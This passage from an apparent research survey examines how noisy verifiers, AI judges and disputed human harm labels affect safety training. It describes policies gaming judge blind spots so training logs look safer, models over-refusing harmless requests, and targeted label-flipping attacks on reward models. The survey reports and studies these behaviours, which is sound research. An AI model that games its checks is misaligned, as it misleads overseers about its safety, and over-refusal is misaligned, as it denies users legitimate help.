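The results show a clear turning point at J = 0. At J = −0.1, the model lost nearly all of its ability to solve the problems. All runs stopped after two passes through the data, with the noisy ones still behind, so the experiment does not establish that noisy runs eventually catch up. Rad and colleagues say they are agnostic about the endpoint.

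At a J of 0.3, accepting bad answers did more damage than rejecting good ones. Rad and colleagues connect this to the long-run rates, but those rates imply the opposite, and the full equation explains the result better. When 87% of answers are bad, σ is about 0.19 if the checker rejects 70% of good answers and 0.44 if it accepts 70% of bad ones, so the signal J/σ is more than twice as strong in the first case. At a violation rate of 1%, however, rejecting good answers slows learning more than accepting bad ones. The common advice that accepting bad answers is the worse error may therefore not apply to the speed of safety training.

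Training also tolerated a lot of random noise in other experiments. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) varied both error rates between 5% and 50% on coding tasks. Every setting with a J of at least 0.4 reached a peak test reward within 0.025 of the cleanest setting's 0.892. The results come from single runs, and reporting the peak makes noisy runs look better. The paper also states that its results do not show which type of error is worse in general.

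Tolerance of noise varies between models, though. Gupta and Joshi report that Qwen2.5-7B scored 72% on a mathematics test when 40% of questions had flipped rewards, against 76% without noise, while Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% were flipped. In another study, which used a fixed training budget and a penalty for moving away from the starting model, random flips lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points. Rad and colleagues show that such a penalty makes the endpoint depend on J, because p settles where the pull of the reward balances the pull toward the starting model.

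**A competing reward.** A clean task reward that favours harm also pulls against the safety signal. The following extension is a derivation from Rad and colleagues' equation, not a result in their paper. Let Δ be the extra task reward from a violation, 0.4 for the coding assistant. The expected score of a harmless output now exceeds that of a harmful one by λJ − Δ, so p changes at the rate

−η × ((λJ − Δ)/σ) × p²(1 − p)²

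where σ is the standard deviation of the combined score. The turning point moves from J = 0 to J = Δ/λ, which is 0.8 for the coding assistant. At the judge's actual J of 0.75, p rises towards 1. Noise has changed the outcome, even though the judge is far better than chance.

The derivation assumes random errors and a fixed Δ, but the gap might shrink if the policy learns to pass the checks without disabling anything. A moving multiplier can also restore the right direction, since it keeps rising until λJ exceeds Δ. This works only if the limit applies to the corrected count of violations.

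### Errors that a policy can exploit

A larger penalty can make up for random misses but not for systematic ones. Suppose the coding judge never flags a program that fails to check a server's security certificate, but flags every other violation. If skipped checks make up 20% of violations, J is still 0.75 at the start. A violation that the judge flags lowers the expected score by 0.075. Skipping the certificate check raises it by 0.425, because the program gains 0.4 in reward and avoids the false alarms that harmless programs can trigger.

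Training therefore replaces the violations the judge catches with the kind it misses. The share of violations flagged falls towards zero, and J falls towards −0.05. The flag rate also falls, so the policy looks safer in the training log. Raising λ makes this slightly worse, because the penalty now applies only to false alarms and to violations the policy is already giving up.

In controlled arithmetic experiments, *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) found that moderate random noise delays training but has little effect on the final result, while systematically accepting wrong answers can do far more damage. When the checker accepted answers that were only approximately right, the share of wrong answers it accepted rose to nearly 100% by about step 50, and training stalled. Gupta and Joshi report that when it accepted any answer containing the word "python", accuracy collapsed to 0.6%, compared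 with 85.6% under clean training. When the trigger word was "Certainly" instead, accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. The damage depended on how much the trigger raised the reward and how often the policy already produced it. The policy did not exploit a trigger that worked only half the time.

Policies also exploit flaws that nobody introduced deliberately. In one study in the survey, a language-model judge tended to accept answers that began like a chain of reasoning, and 94% of the policy's outputs became the phrase "Thought Process:". In another, five of ten runs collapsed, mostly into empty answers. Adding more judges may not help much, because judges share many of the same errors. One study estimated that nine leading models were equivalent to about two independent votes.

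Some systematic errors do not lead to collapse. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studies a deployed suite of programming tests that already accepted some wrong solutions. Gupta and Joshi report that these leaky tests raised the training reward by 8.37 points with almost no effect on accuracy on new problems. The errors did not grow over 800 steps, apparently because the policy did not learn to trigger them at will.

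*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) argues that wrong reference answers are a more persistent problem than faulty checkers, which engineers can often fix. According to the survey, reference answers taken from a model's own mistakes lowered scores by 1.5 points on average when they made up 10% of the data and by 9.8 points when they made up all of it. The correction for random errors failed on this data even when it used the true error rates.

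### Why training data cannot reveal misses

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that the training log alone is not enough to detect exploitation. RLVR is reinforcement learning with rewards from an automatic checker. The proof compares two worlds with the same checker, the same starting policy and the same random choices. Every accepted answer is correct in one world, but some are wrong in the other. Training never uses the true labels, so both worlds produce the same outputs, verdicts and updates at every step. Any alarm based on the log must therefore go off equally often in both.

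Even when a designer knows that some accepted answers are wrong, the log doesn't show which ones. Moya and colleagues also prove that no adjustment based only on the log can guarantee fewer accepted errors without losing correct answers. If an adjustment reduces errors under one assignment of true labels, it reduces correct answers when the correct and wrong labels are swapped. However, the result rules out only guarantees that hold for every assignment of true labels. A designer who knows that skipping a certificate check is always wrong has information that isn't in the log, and can search for answers that skip the check.

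Accepted errors do not always come to dominate the accepted answers. Moya and colleagues show that their share grows through two effects. The reward gradient favours errors in proportion to their current share. Learning to produce correct answers instead of rejected ones can also make errors more likely if they share features with correct answers, though this second effect can instead make errors less likely. In one simulation, correctness declined throughout when 50% of the accepted answers were wrong at the start, rose and then declined when 30% were wrong, and kept improving when 10% were wrong.

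Audits, in which someone checks the true label of an accepted answer, add the missing information. Moya and colleagues' method estimates the parameter change that would make the audited errors less likely, then removes the part that would affect the overall acceptance rate. If audits cover all the errors, any probability the correction takes from errors goes to correct answers.

They tested this on a small language model, Qwen2-0.5B, that had to replace a sequence of digits according to given rules. The checker looked only at the last two digits, and each prompt contained a hint that was right in those two digits but wrong elsewhere. After ordinary GRPO training, the checker accepted 99.4% of answers, but only 2.2% of all answers were correct. Auditing every accepted answer raised correctness to 97.2%, and auditing a random quarter of them raised it to 95.2%.

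Accepted errors were common in this test because the researchers had trained the starting model on as many errors as correct answers. The coding assistant's misses are only 0.2% of its outputs, or about one in 470 of the outputs the judge passes. Auditing a random quarter of the passed outputs would find one miss for every 2,000 outputs the assistant produces. Each miss found would have to count four times to represent those the audit skipped, which would make the correction noisy. The method also assumes the auditor is right, which is less realistic for harm than for digits because people can disagree about what is harmful.

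Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which a perfect checker took over at regular intervals. Using it every tenth step was enough to turn a plateau into a delay. Preventing collapse required using it every second step, and even then the policy kept producing the trigger.

### False alarms and over-refusal

False alarms seem an obvious explanation for over-refusal. The best causal evidence that they can produce it comes from a task unrelated to harm. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) trained models to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". An accepted answer earned a reward of 1, a rejected answer 0 and "I don't know" 0.5. Rejecting a correct answer corresponds to a false alarm, and "I don't know" corresponds to a refusal.

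The 750 training questions included 12 about capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia, that Llama-3.1-8B answered correctly. Yue and Vance copied one judge's rejections and changed only the verdicts on those 12 answers. They then tested the trained model on other former-state capitals it had known, using questions that were not in the training set. It refused 5% of them when all 12 answers had been accepted and 90% when all 12 had been rejected. With random rejections of the same overall strictness, it refused only 4% to 5%.

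Training did not remove the models' ability to name the capitals. When Yue and Vance blocked "I don't know" in Llama models trained with strict judges, the models correctly named 95% of the capitals they had refused to give. The models also distinguished former from present-day states more sharply than the judges did. One judge rejected 84% of Llama's correct answers about former states and 46% of those about present-day states, while the model trained on its verdicts refused 89% of questions about former states and 5% of those about present-day states. A majority vote of five judges led to the same loss of correct answers, because the judges rejected many of the same ones. Overall accuracy and refusal rates did not reveal this loss.

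The effect was broader when correct answers to all kinds of questions were wrongly rejected. On one dataset, the answer key rejected more than a third of correct answers, and by the end of four of six runs, a Qwen model answered "I don't know" to every question.

It is unclear whether the same happens with harm. Yue and Vance collected answers to 1,200 harmless and 500 harmful requests in ten categories and had two judges score them. Yue and Vance expected wrong rejections to cluster in certain categories, but no category's rate was more than ten percentage points above the median. The task therefore could not test the mechanism, and they trained no models on it.

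*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi et al., 2026) argues for the rival explanation, that refusals spread from harmful training prompts to harmless ones with similar wording, even without false alarms. For example, a request for help with a fake testimonial video also contains innocent phrases, such as "create a video", and training links these to refusal too.

Xue and colleagues removed the harmful content from their training prompts and used the remaining text as test prompts. Before training, a version of Llama 3 without safety training refused 4% of these harmless prompts. After fine-tuning on refusals of the harmful originals, along with ordinary requests and helpful answers, it refused 71%. The refusal rate fell to 45% for the loosest paraphrases, as expected if refusals spread by similarity.

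Reinforcement learning produced a similar effect. When the training mix included ordinary harmless requests, refusals of harmless prompts from JailbreakBench, a safety benchmark, rose from 10% to 67%. They rose only to 18% when the harmless requests were modelled on the harmful ones. Part of this improvement came from the model refusing less in general, since harmful requests on another benchmark succeeded 9.7% of the time instead of 0.3%. Xue and colleagues do not report how often their rule-based reward was wrong, so the fine-tuning results are better evidence that models can learn to refuse harmless prompts without false alarms.

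Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) offer a gradient-based explanation in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*. They fine-tuned three models on 20,000 ordinary examples and 1,000 harmful prompts paired with refusals. As the models refused more harmful prompts, they also refused more harmless prompts that look harmful, such as "How to kill a python process", and ended up refusing more than 20% of these harmless prompts. The gradients for the two kinds of prompt were similar throughout training, so an update that made a model more likely to refuse one kind also made it more likely to refuse the other.

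Two other papers suggest that the form of the training matters. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) separates the stock refusal in a training answer from the explanation that follows it, and finds that the stock refusal contributes significantly to over-refusal. In *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, Kim and Kumar (2026) attribute over-refusal to reasoning that acts as a "rubber stamp" for a decision the model has already made. They gave four reasoning models 1,000 harmful prompts and found that the reasoning rarely explored a harmful interpretation. When it did, the final answer tended to be harmful too. This is only indirect evidence about over-refusal, because the prompts were clearly harmful.

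False alarms can cause over-refusal, but so can correct labels. In both cases, the policy generalizes from a few examples to everything that resembles them. False alarms require better labels. If refusals have spread from harmful prompts, the policy instead needs harmless examples that closely resemble those prompts. Most of the coding assistant's flagged outputs are false alarms, so sorting a few hundred of them by type of task would show which tasks the judge wrongly discourages. If the assistant also refuses harmless tasks of a type that the judge rarely flags, false alarms are probably not the cause.

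## How much people agree about harm

The coding judge's error rates only make sense if each program is either harmful or harmless and somebody knows which. For most harms, the labels come from human raters, who often disagree. Harm labels are slightly noisier than quality labels in one dataset but much cleaner in another, even though whether an output is harmful depends partly on values.

### Raw agreement and kappa

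The simplest measure is *raw agreement*, the share of items that two raters label the same way. It can be high by chance. If two people each call a random 99% of outputs harmless without reading them, they agree about 98% of the time. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

κ = (raw agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often the raters would be expected to agree if each assigned labels at random but kept using each label at the same rate. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and a κ of 0 means agreement no better than chance.

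Suppose two people review the coding assistant's programs. Each makes errors at the same rates as the judge, 20% misses and 5% false alarms, and their errors are independent.

| | 1% of programs harmful | 50% of programs harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 90% | 79% |
| Chance agreement | 89% | 51% |
| κ | 0.10 | 0.58 |

When 1% of programs are harmful, nearly all the agreement comes from programs that neither reviewer flags. Out of 10,000 programs, both reviewers flag only 89, while exactly one reviewer flags about 970. The reviewers are equally accurate in both columns, but their raw agreement is higher and their kappa much lower when harm is rare. Neither measure can be compared across datasets with very different shares of harmful items.

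For two equally accurate raters with independent errors, kappa depends on net detection J as follows:

κ = J² × p(1 − p) / (f(1 − f))

Here p is the true share of harmful items and f is the share that each rater flags. If both are about half, κ is J². A κ of 0.5 then corresponds to a J of 0.71, slightly worse than the coding judge's 0.75.

### Harm compared with helpfulness

The fairest test of whether people agree less about harm than about helpfulness has the same people judge both. Safe RLHF (Dai et al.) reports that crowdworkers agreed 69.00% of the time on helpfulness and 66.53% of the time on safety, a gap of only about 2.5 percentage points. Asking for a single overall preference lowered agreement more, to 61.65%, and the researchers' approval rate in spot checks fell from at least 90% to below 80%. To give an overall preference, annotators must also decide how much helpfulness is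 worth a given amount of harm, and they can disagree about that too.

*RMB* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for reward models, reports more agreement about harmlessness than about helpfulness, the opposite of Safe RLHF. Its student annotators agreed 70% of the time on helpfulness and 86% on harmlessness. If chance agreement is 50%, these figures correspond to a κ of 0.40 for helpfulness and 0.72 for harmlessness, compared with 0.38 and 0.33 in Safe RLHF. If every disagreement were an independent mistake, a harm label would be wrong about 8% of the time in RMB and 21% of the time in Safe RLHF.

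*SHARD* (Manoranjan, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), a third study, trained models to give more helpful answers to sensitive prompts. In a sample of 50 comparisons, it measured how often an AI judge matched the majority of three crowdworkers, and reported 81.6% agreement on harmlessness. This seems to support RMB's result, but it doesn't measure how much people agree with each other. The judge could also call a comparison a tie, and in the main experiments it did so for more than 90% of harmlessness comparisons. A judge that always answered "tie" would match the majority whenever most of the crowdworkers saw no difference. The crowdworkers' agreement with each other was moderate for helpfulness (κ = 0.48), but the paper doesn't report it for harmlessness, so it can't show whether people agree more about harmlessness or helpfulness.

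### Why the figures differ

Other studies measured agreement on harm alone. *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (Chehbouni, Colaço Carr et al., 2024) audited Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data, a widely used set of human preferences. The auditors took 400 answers that Anthropic's crowdworkers had preferred as less harmful and sorted them twice into acceptable, unhelpful and harmful. The κ of 0.50 measures agreement among the auditors, not the crowdworkers.

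A κ of 0.50 implies that about 30% of the answers received two different labels, yet the totals hardly changed. The harmful class had 162 answers in the first round of labels and 170 in the second. This kind of disagreement barely affects the average cost that a constraint depends on, but it changes which answers the policy learns to avoid. In one disputed answer, the assistant wished that the Black Lives Matter movement were less confrontational. One auditor considered this harmful and another acceptable.

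In *Paved with True Intents*, Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026) collected the AIMS dataset, for which people labelled prompts instead of answers. They chose difficult prompts, which a classifier had given a 35% to 65% probability of harm. On the 225 prompts that more than one person labelled, agreement was κ = 0.55. Annotators used a four-level scale from completely safe to completely harmful, and most disagreements were between neighbouring levels. The new labels matched the original dataset's labels on only 72% of prompts.

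Two studies from 2025 mark the extremes, using measures on which, as with kappa, 1 is perfect agreement. *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (2025) reports a reliability of about 0.80 for ratings of how harmful models' answers were. Raters most often disagreed over whether an answer was a complete refusal or a harmless reply, which matters little for safety. *Whose View of Safety?* (2025) reports only 0.24 for raters from 30 demographic groups, who judged 1,000 pairs of prompts and AI-generated images.

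| Study | Raters | What they judged | Helpfulness | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dai and colleagues | Crowdworkers | Answers, many to provocative prompts | 69.00% | 66.53% |
| Zhou and colleagues | Students | Pairs of answers to real users' prompts | 70% | 86% |
| Manoranjan and colleagues | Crowdworkers | Pairs of answers to sensitive prompts | κ 0.48 | Not reported |
| Chehbouni and colleagues | The auditors | Single answers, in three classes | – | κ 0.50 |
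| Ferrao and colleagues | Annotators | Borderline prompts, safe or harmful | – | κ 0.55 |
| *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* | Annotators | Answers to attempts to provoke harm | – | 0.80 |
| *Whose View of Safety?* | 30 demographic groups | AI-generated images | – | 0.24 |

Much of the spread probably comes from how hard the comparisons are. In RewardBench, an older benchmark, raters choose between a refusal and a harmful answer. Zhou and colleagues found that GPT-4 matched human choices on 89.1% of these pairs, but on only 78.0% of their own harmlessness pairs, where both answers may be harmless and one is merely better.

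Agreement also depends on what people are asked. Zhou and colleagues gave the students a list of features that a good answer to each prompt might have and asked them to pick the five most important before deciding, which probably made their standards more alike. Anthropic's crowdworkers had no definition of harm, and their attempts to provoke the model ranged from requests about violent crime to questions about alphabet soup.

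Raters who resemble each other may also agree for reasons unrelated to accuracy. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) used language models as annotators on BeaverTails, a collection of answers labelled for safety. Each pair of models disagreed on 10% to 20% of the answers. The paper cites earlier findings that people disagree more than models do on such tasks. But models share many errors, so replacing people with them could raise agreement without making the labels more accurate.

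### Mistakes, ambiguity and values

Reviewers may disagree because of careless errors, stable differences in values, or ambiguity in the case itself, and the right response depends on the cause. Suppose one of the coding assistant's programs skips a certificate check, and the prompt doesn't say whether it will run on a public server or on a test machine with no outside connection. Two reviewers might disagree but would agree if they knew where it would run. That kind of information wouldn't resolve a disagreement about whether collecting people's public profiles into a database invades their privacy.

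One round of labels cannot distinguish raters who are unsure from raters who consistently disagree with each other. Suppose 60% of ratings for some output are "harmful". Every rater might be unsure and say "harmful" with a probability of 60%, or 60% of raters might always say "harmful" and the other 40% never. Two randomly chosen raters agree 52% of the time in both cases (0.6² + 0.4²). Telling the cases apart requires the same person to rate the output again. That person's two ratings would agree 52% of the time in the first case and always in the second.

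Even a repeat test can't detect when raters understand the question differently. A rater who takes "harmful" to mean "illegal" may answer consistently and still disagree with someone who takes it to mean "likely to hurt somebody". A clearer question could resolve that disagreement.

Expertise doesn't guarantee agreement. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), board-certified psychiatrists judged AI responses about mental health and did not reach a reliable consensus. The paper attributes this to different clinical frameworks and norms, so better-qualified raters would not necessarily agree more.

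Evidence also suggests that ordinary raters differ in stable ways. In *PluriHarms* (2026), 100 people each rated 150 prompts for harm. Traits such as education and experience of toxicity helped explain their disagreement, partly because the traits' effects depended on the content of the prompt. Predictions were significantly more accurate when tailored to individual raters. Knowing who the rater was would help much less if the disagreement came only from carelessness.

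### Raters who disagree with themselves

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that many ratings do not express a settled view. They reanalysed the PluriHarms ratings, which run from 0 to 100, and looked for pairs of similar prompts that the same person had rated. Three of the seven pairs they found made essentially the same request in different words. For these, 16.7% of raters gave the two versions scores more than 30 points apart. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's controls and 0 to a reworded version. Another gave 93 and 12 to two requests for help taking apart an app to find its security flaws.

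Quality ratings may be just as unstable. In PRISM, where people scored chatbots' answers in conversations, one person scored the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The typical PRISM rater gave scores at least 15 points apart on 56% of similar pairs, compared with 37% in PluriHarms. However, PRISM's raters had more to consider, and PRISM had the lower rate of inconsistency in the main analysis, which pooled the pairs.

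To compare raters, Ghafouri and colleagues grouped the PluriHarms prompts by theme, such as self-harm or privacy, and calculated

inconsistency = (variance of a person's ratings within a theme) / (expected variance of as many of that person's ratings picked at random)

An inconsistency score near 1 means a person's ratings vary as much within a theme as across all prompts. Most people scored below 1, and there was no separate cluster of bad raters. The more consistent half rated prompts 13.19 points more harmful on average than the less consistent half. The correlation between inconsistency and average harm rating was −0.65.

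Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency biases harm labels towards leniency. This is plausible, but a theme contains both mild and serious prompts, so someone who distinguishes carefully between them gets a higher inconsistency score than someone who considers almost everything about self-harm very harmful. Some of the 13-point gap may therefore reflect the difference between people who judge case by case and people who condemn whole topics, and the stricter ratings are not necessarily better.

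Demographic, political and psychological traits explained little or none of the variation in raters' inconsistency, so screening raters by background would not remove the inconsistent ones. Background helps to predict how harmful people find particular prompts, but repeating items is a better check for inconsistency. Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that repeating 5% of the items in a $5,000 labelling project would cost $250.

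Dropping the inconsistent half of raters would reverse the majority label for about 11% of prompts, less than the 18.6% reported in the paper's abstract. In the appendix's simulations, five-rater panels of consistent raters reversed 17 of 150 labels compared with panels drawn from everyone, and panels of inconsistent raters reversed 11. Together these make 28 labels, or 18.7%, so the abstract's figure seems to combine the two. The researchers leave open whether such filtering would improve a reward model.

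### Majority labels or the full distribution

Most training pipelines reduce several ratings to one label by majority vote. This reduces careless errors, prevents one eccentric rater from deciding what the policy may output, and gives designers a rule they can state and defend. A policy also has to produce some response even when people disagree.

When people disagree about whether an output is harmful, the majority label from a small panel is unstable. If 60% of people consider an answer harmful, a panel of three will label it harmful 65% of the time, and two such panels will disagree 46% of the time. A panel of 101 will label it harmful about 98% of the time. The larger panel gives a stable label, but that label doesn't show that 40% of people disagree with it.

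One alternative that keeps the distribution of ratings is to set the cost to the share of raters who consider the output harmful. In the earlier example of a user who asks how to take a party drug with the least risk, answering earns 0.4 more reward than refusing, the penalty weight λ is 0.5, and 60% of raters consider the answer harmful. With a majority label, the penalty is 0.5 and the policy learns to refuse. With the share as the cost, the penalty is 0.3 and the policy learns to answer. Neither cost teaches it to answer 40% of the time. Without a penalty for moving away from the starting model, training pushes the policy towards whichever response scores higher, so the policy still ends up following only one group of raters.

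The full distribution of ratings has a clearer advantage over the majority label when the policy can change its answer. Suppose 45% of raters object to a plain answer about the drug, but only 10% object if it includes a warning about doses and emergency symptoms. The majority label is "harmless" for both versions, so a penalty based on that label gives the policy no reason to add the warning. If the penalty is based on the share of raters who object, adding the warning reduces it from 0.225 to 0.05.

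When a policy is trained under a limit on harm, how the designer combines ratings also affects how much harm counts toward that limit. If 5% of a policy's outputs are answers that 40% of raters consider harmful, a majority label counts none of them. Averaging the shares adds two percentage points to the measured harm, which uses up a 2% limit. If 60% of raters object instead, the majority label adds five points and averaging adds three. A limit on harm therefore means little unless the designer also specifies how to combine the ratings.

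Training evidence favours keeping more of the ratings, though not decisively. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety* (2025) fine-tuned models using five ways of handling disagreement among raters and measured how much each reduced toxicity compared with an untrained control.

| Treatment of ratings | Reduction in toxicity score |
|---|---|
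| Keep every rating | 0.242 |
| Average the ratings | 0.229 |
| Majority vote | 0.158 |
| Pick one rating at random | 0.146 |
| Keep only unanimous items | 0.039 |

Keeping every rating provides more training examples, and requiring unanimity leaves fewer, so the amount of data may explain part of the difference. Averaging's better result than majority voting is more informative because averaging doesn't have this advantage. Lower toxicity is only one goal, and it doesn't show whether the models handled contested requests in a way more people would accept.

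*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) trained classifiers on posts that annotators had labelled as hateful, offensive or normal. A classifier trained on the share of votes each label received did not significantly outperform one trained on majority labels for any group of disputed posts. A third classifier, which predicted each annotator's label separately and then averaged the predictions, did worst on disputed posts. Each of the three matched the majority label on roughly 70% of these posts. The paper suggests *jury learning*, in which the designer chooses how much weight each group of annotators gets, as a stronger alternative.

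Keeping the distribution of ratings also keeps the noise in them. A cost of 0.4 could mean that 40% of people firmly object, or that everyone is guessing. Ghafouri and colleagues therefore recommend testing whether people stand by their ratings before deciding how to combine them. They would exclude or give less weight to ratings that don't reflect a settled view, and keep the disagreements that remain.

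Some teams discard contested items, so the policy gets no direct guidance on those requests. Because refusals learned on other prompts can spread to similarly worded ones, the policy may well refuse a question about safer drug use.

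## Reward models trained on uncertain harm labels

When a policy learns from a reward model and a cost model, errors in the human labels affect it only through those models' scores. If the errors are random, a model can still rank answers correctly, but it learns smaller score gaps between them.

### How flipped labels shrink a gap

Suppose that 95% of careful annotators would call answer A more harmful than answer B. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the gap between the two costs is the log-odds of that preference:

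C(A) − C(B) = ln(0.95 / 0.05) = 2.94

Now suppose that annotators accidentally reverse one label in five. The share of labels that mark A as more harmful falls to

0.95 × 0.80 + 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.77

and the cost model learns a gap of ln(0.77 / 0.23) = 1.21. Collecting more labels of the same quality only makes the estimate of 77% more precise.

In general, if the true preference is P and a share e of labels is reversed, the model learns e + (1 − 2e)P. The order of the two answers survives as long as e is below one half. Strong preferences lose the most:

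| True preference | True gap | Gap learned with 20% flips | Share of the gap that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 0.24 | 59% |
| 80% | 1.39 | 0.75 | 54% |
| 95% | 2.94 | 1.21 | 41% |
| 99% | 4.60 | 1.35 | 29% |

With 20% flips, even unanimous annotators would produce a gap of only 1.39.

This matters when a designer combines the cost with a reward learned from cleaner labels. Suppose that 90% of annotators find A more helpful than B, and that the helpfulness labels contain no errors. The reward gap is then 2.20 in favour of A. With a fixed weight λ of 1 and correct harm labels, A scores about 0.7 lower than B overall. With the same λ and 20% of the harm labels flipped, A scores about 1.0 higher, so the policy learns to prefer the more harmful answer.

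Raising λ to 2.44 would restore the intended penalty for this pair, but it would penalize the 60% pair 45% more than intended, because that pair's gap shrank less. No single weight corrects both penalties, and a weight high enough for serious harm encourages over-refusal on mild cases. The opposite imbalance can occur in datasets such as RMB, where people agreed more about harmlessness than about helpfulness. There, the reward gaps would shrink more and the same weights would favour caution.

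A moving multiplier compensates for some of this, but the flips also distort the average cost that it responds to. Suppose a cost model outputs the log-odds of an "unsafe" label, and the limit on average cost is 0. 80% of a policy's answers have a 20% chance of being harmful, and the rest have a 99.9% chance. With correct labels, the costs are −1.39 and 6.91, and the average is 0.27, which exceeds the limit. With 20% of labels flipped, the costs are −0.75 and 1.38, and the average is −0.33, so the policy meets the limit even though a fifth of its answers are almost certainly harmful.

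Unequal error rates also move the zero point. With the coding judge's error rates (20% misses and 5% false alarms), an output gets a cost above zero only if its true chance of being harmful exceeds 60%.

### Experiments with flipped labels

Several teams have deliberately flipped harm labels to study the effect. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, using PKU-SafeRLHF, a public collection of answers rated for the severity of harm. They reduced the ratings to two classes, flipped 20% of the labels in each direction and trained small reward models on the noisy labels. They assume that similar answers should have similar labels, so their method, SelectiveRM, compares each label with the model's predictions for similar answers and leaves out the examples that fit worst, up to the estimated share of wrong labels. On clean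 test labels, models trained the ordinary way explained 64% of the variance, and models trained with SelectiveRM explained 77%. SelectiveRM models did only slightly better, at 79%, when 5% of the labels were flipped.

In a follow-up, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CleanRM*, made the chance of a flip vary from answer to answer, and set aside 5% of the training data with correct labels. CleanRM uses the correct labels to estimate a miss rate and a false-alarm rate for each answer. It then replaces each label r, which is 1 or 0, with

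(r − false-alarm rate) / (1 − miss rate − false-alarm rate)

This applies the earlier correction for the judge's flag rate to each label, again dividing by J. With the coding judge's error rates, a flagged output would get a label of 1.27 and an unflagged one −0.07. Over many labels, these average to 1 for harmful outputs and 0 for harmless ones. The correction depends on having the right rate for each answer. With one rate for the whole dataset, the explained variance on PKU-SafeRLHF fell from 80% to 69%.

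Both papers then used the reward models' scores to train policies with GRPO for 20 steps. An AI judge measured how often the policies answered safely on three sets of jailbreak prompts, which try to get around a model's safety training. Each cell below gives the percentage of safe answers on HarmBench, FFT and DAN. The first two policies come from the SelectiveRM paper and the last two from the CleanRM paper.

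| Policy | Ordinary reward model | SelectiveRM | CleanRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.7 / 21.7 / 65.8 | 74.5 / 26.8 / 68.4 | – |
| LLaMA2-7B | 95.3 / 78.4 / 78.2 | 96.5 / 82.0 / 79.5 | – |
| Qwen3-8B | 66.5 / 28.7 / 59.5 | 72.7 / 43.2 / 66.1 | 79.4 / 51.5 / 75.0 |
| LLaMA3.1-8B | 52.2 / 39.9 / 46.3 | 64.8 / 54.4 / 53.1 | 69.6 / 58.2 / 57.5 |

Better handling of noise led to safer policies in every comparison. Some of the differences are small, and 1.8 points on HarmBench's 2,000 prompts could be chance, but CleanRM's gains of 11 to 23 points are too large to be. Neither comparison includes a policy trained on the original labels, so the results don't show how much the flipped labels reduced safety or how much of that loss the methods recovered. The test prompts were also all attempts to provoke harm, and the judge counted refusals as safe, so a policy that refused everything would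 have scored 100%.

These experiments also leave out the imbalance between reward and cost. The policies learned from harm scores alone, and GRPO divides each group's scores by their standard deviation, so shrinking all the gaps between scores by the same factor would have had no effect. The ordinary reward models must have done worse because they ranked answers in the wrong order or distorted the gaps unevenly.

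Yang, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Robustness for LLM Safety Alignment via Selective Geometry Control*, flipped up to 40% of the preferences in a smaller version of PKU-SafeRLHF. They used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. GPT-4.1-mini compared the policy's answers with the answers the dataset's annotators had preferred. DPO's win rate dropped markedly as more preferences were flipped. Their own method, ShaPO, did better at every flip rate. It looks for the small change in safety-related parameters that would do the most damage, and trains the policy to stay safe under that change.

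Besides protecting parameters, the most robust version of ShaPO had the advantage of scores from an existing cost model that had never seen the flipped labels. In a separate test without flips, adding those scores to DPO cut unsafe answers on four other benchmarks from 28.8% to 17.3%, and protecting the parameters as well cut them to 16.0%. Most of that gain came from the cost model, and the same may be true when labels are noisy.

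Flipped labels do far more damage when they are concentrated in the comparisons that matter most for safety. In *SAFER*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained reward models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters on about 102,000 safety comparisons. They flipped the labels on some comparisons, chosen either at random or for their importance to safety. The table gives the percentage of safety pairs that each model ordered correctly on RewardBench.

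| Comparisons flipped | 0% | 0.5% | 1% | 2.5% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B model, random | 92.3 | 93.2 | 91.9 | 92.0 | 92.8 |
| 1B model, targeted | 92.3 | 83.1 | 79.7 | 78.1 | 71.8 |
| 3B model, random | 94.9 | 94.7 | 94.5 | 93.9 | 93.9 |
| 3B model, targeted | 94.9 | 86.9 | 84.2 | 82.2 | 75.1 |

Random flips made almost no difference, but about 500 targeted flips lowered the smaller model's score by nine points. Accuracy on ordinary chat stayed around 90%, so a general quality test would not have revealed the damage. A spot check like the one in Safe RLHF, which accepted batches with 90% agreement, would not have revealed it either. Shi and colleagues simulated an attack, but annotators who all misread the same instruction could produce concentrated errors by accident. The team did not train policies on these reward models, so the effect on behaviour is unknown.

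The flip rate of real datasets is unknown, so Pan and colleagues estimated it with Cleanlab, a program that flags labels that conflict with a model's predictions. It flagged 1.4% of PKU-SafeRLHF and 39% of Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data. Neither figure is a true error rate. Cleanlab can't detect errors that the model has learned to reproduce, so 1.4% may be too low. The Anthropic data record which of two answers an annotator preferred, and the preferred answer to one prompt can be worse than the rejected answer to another. Treating those preferences as labels for single answers would create conflicts even if every annotator had been right.

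### Why heavy noise can look harmless

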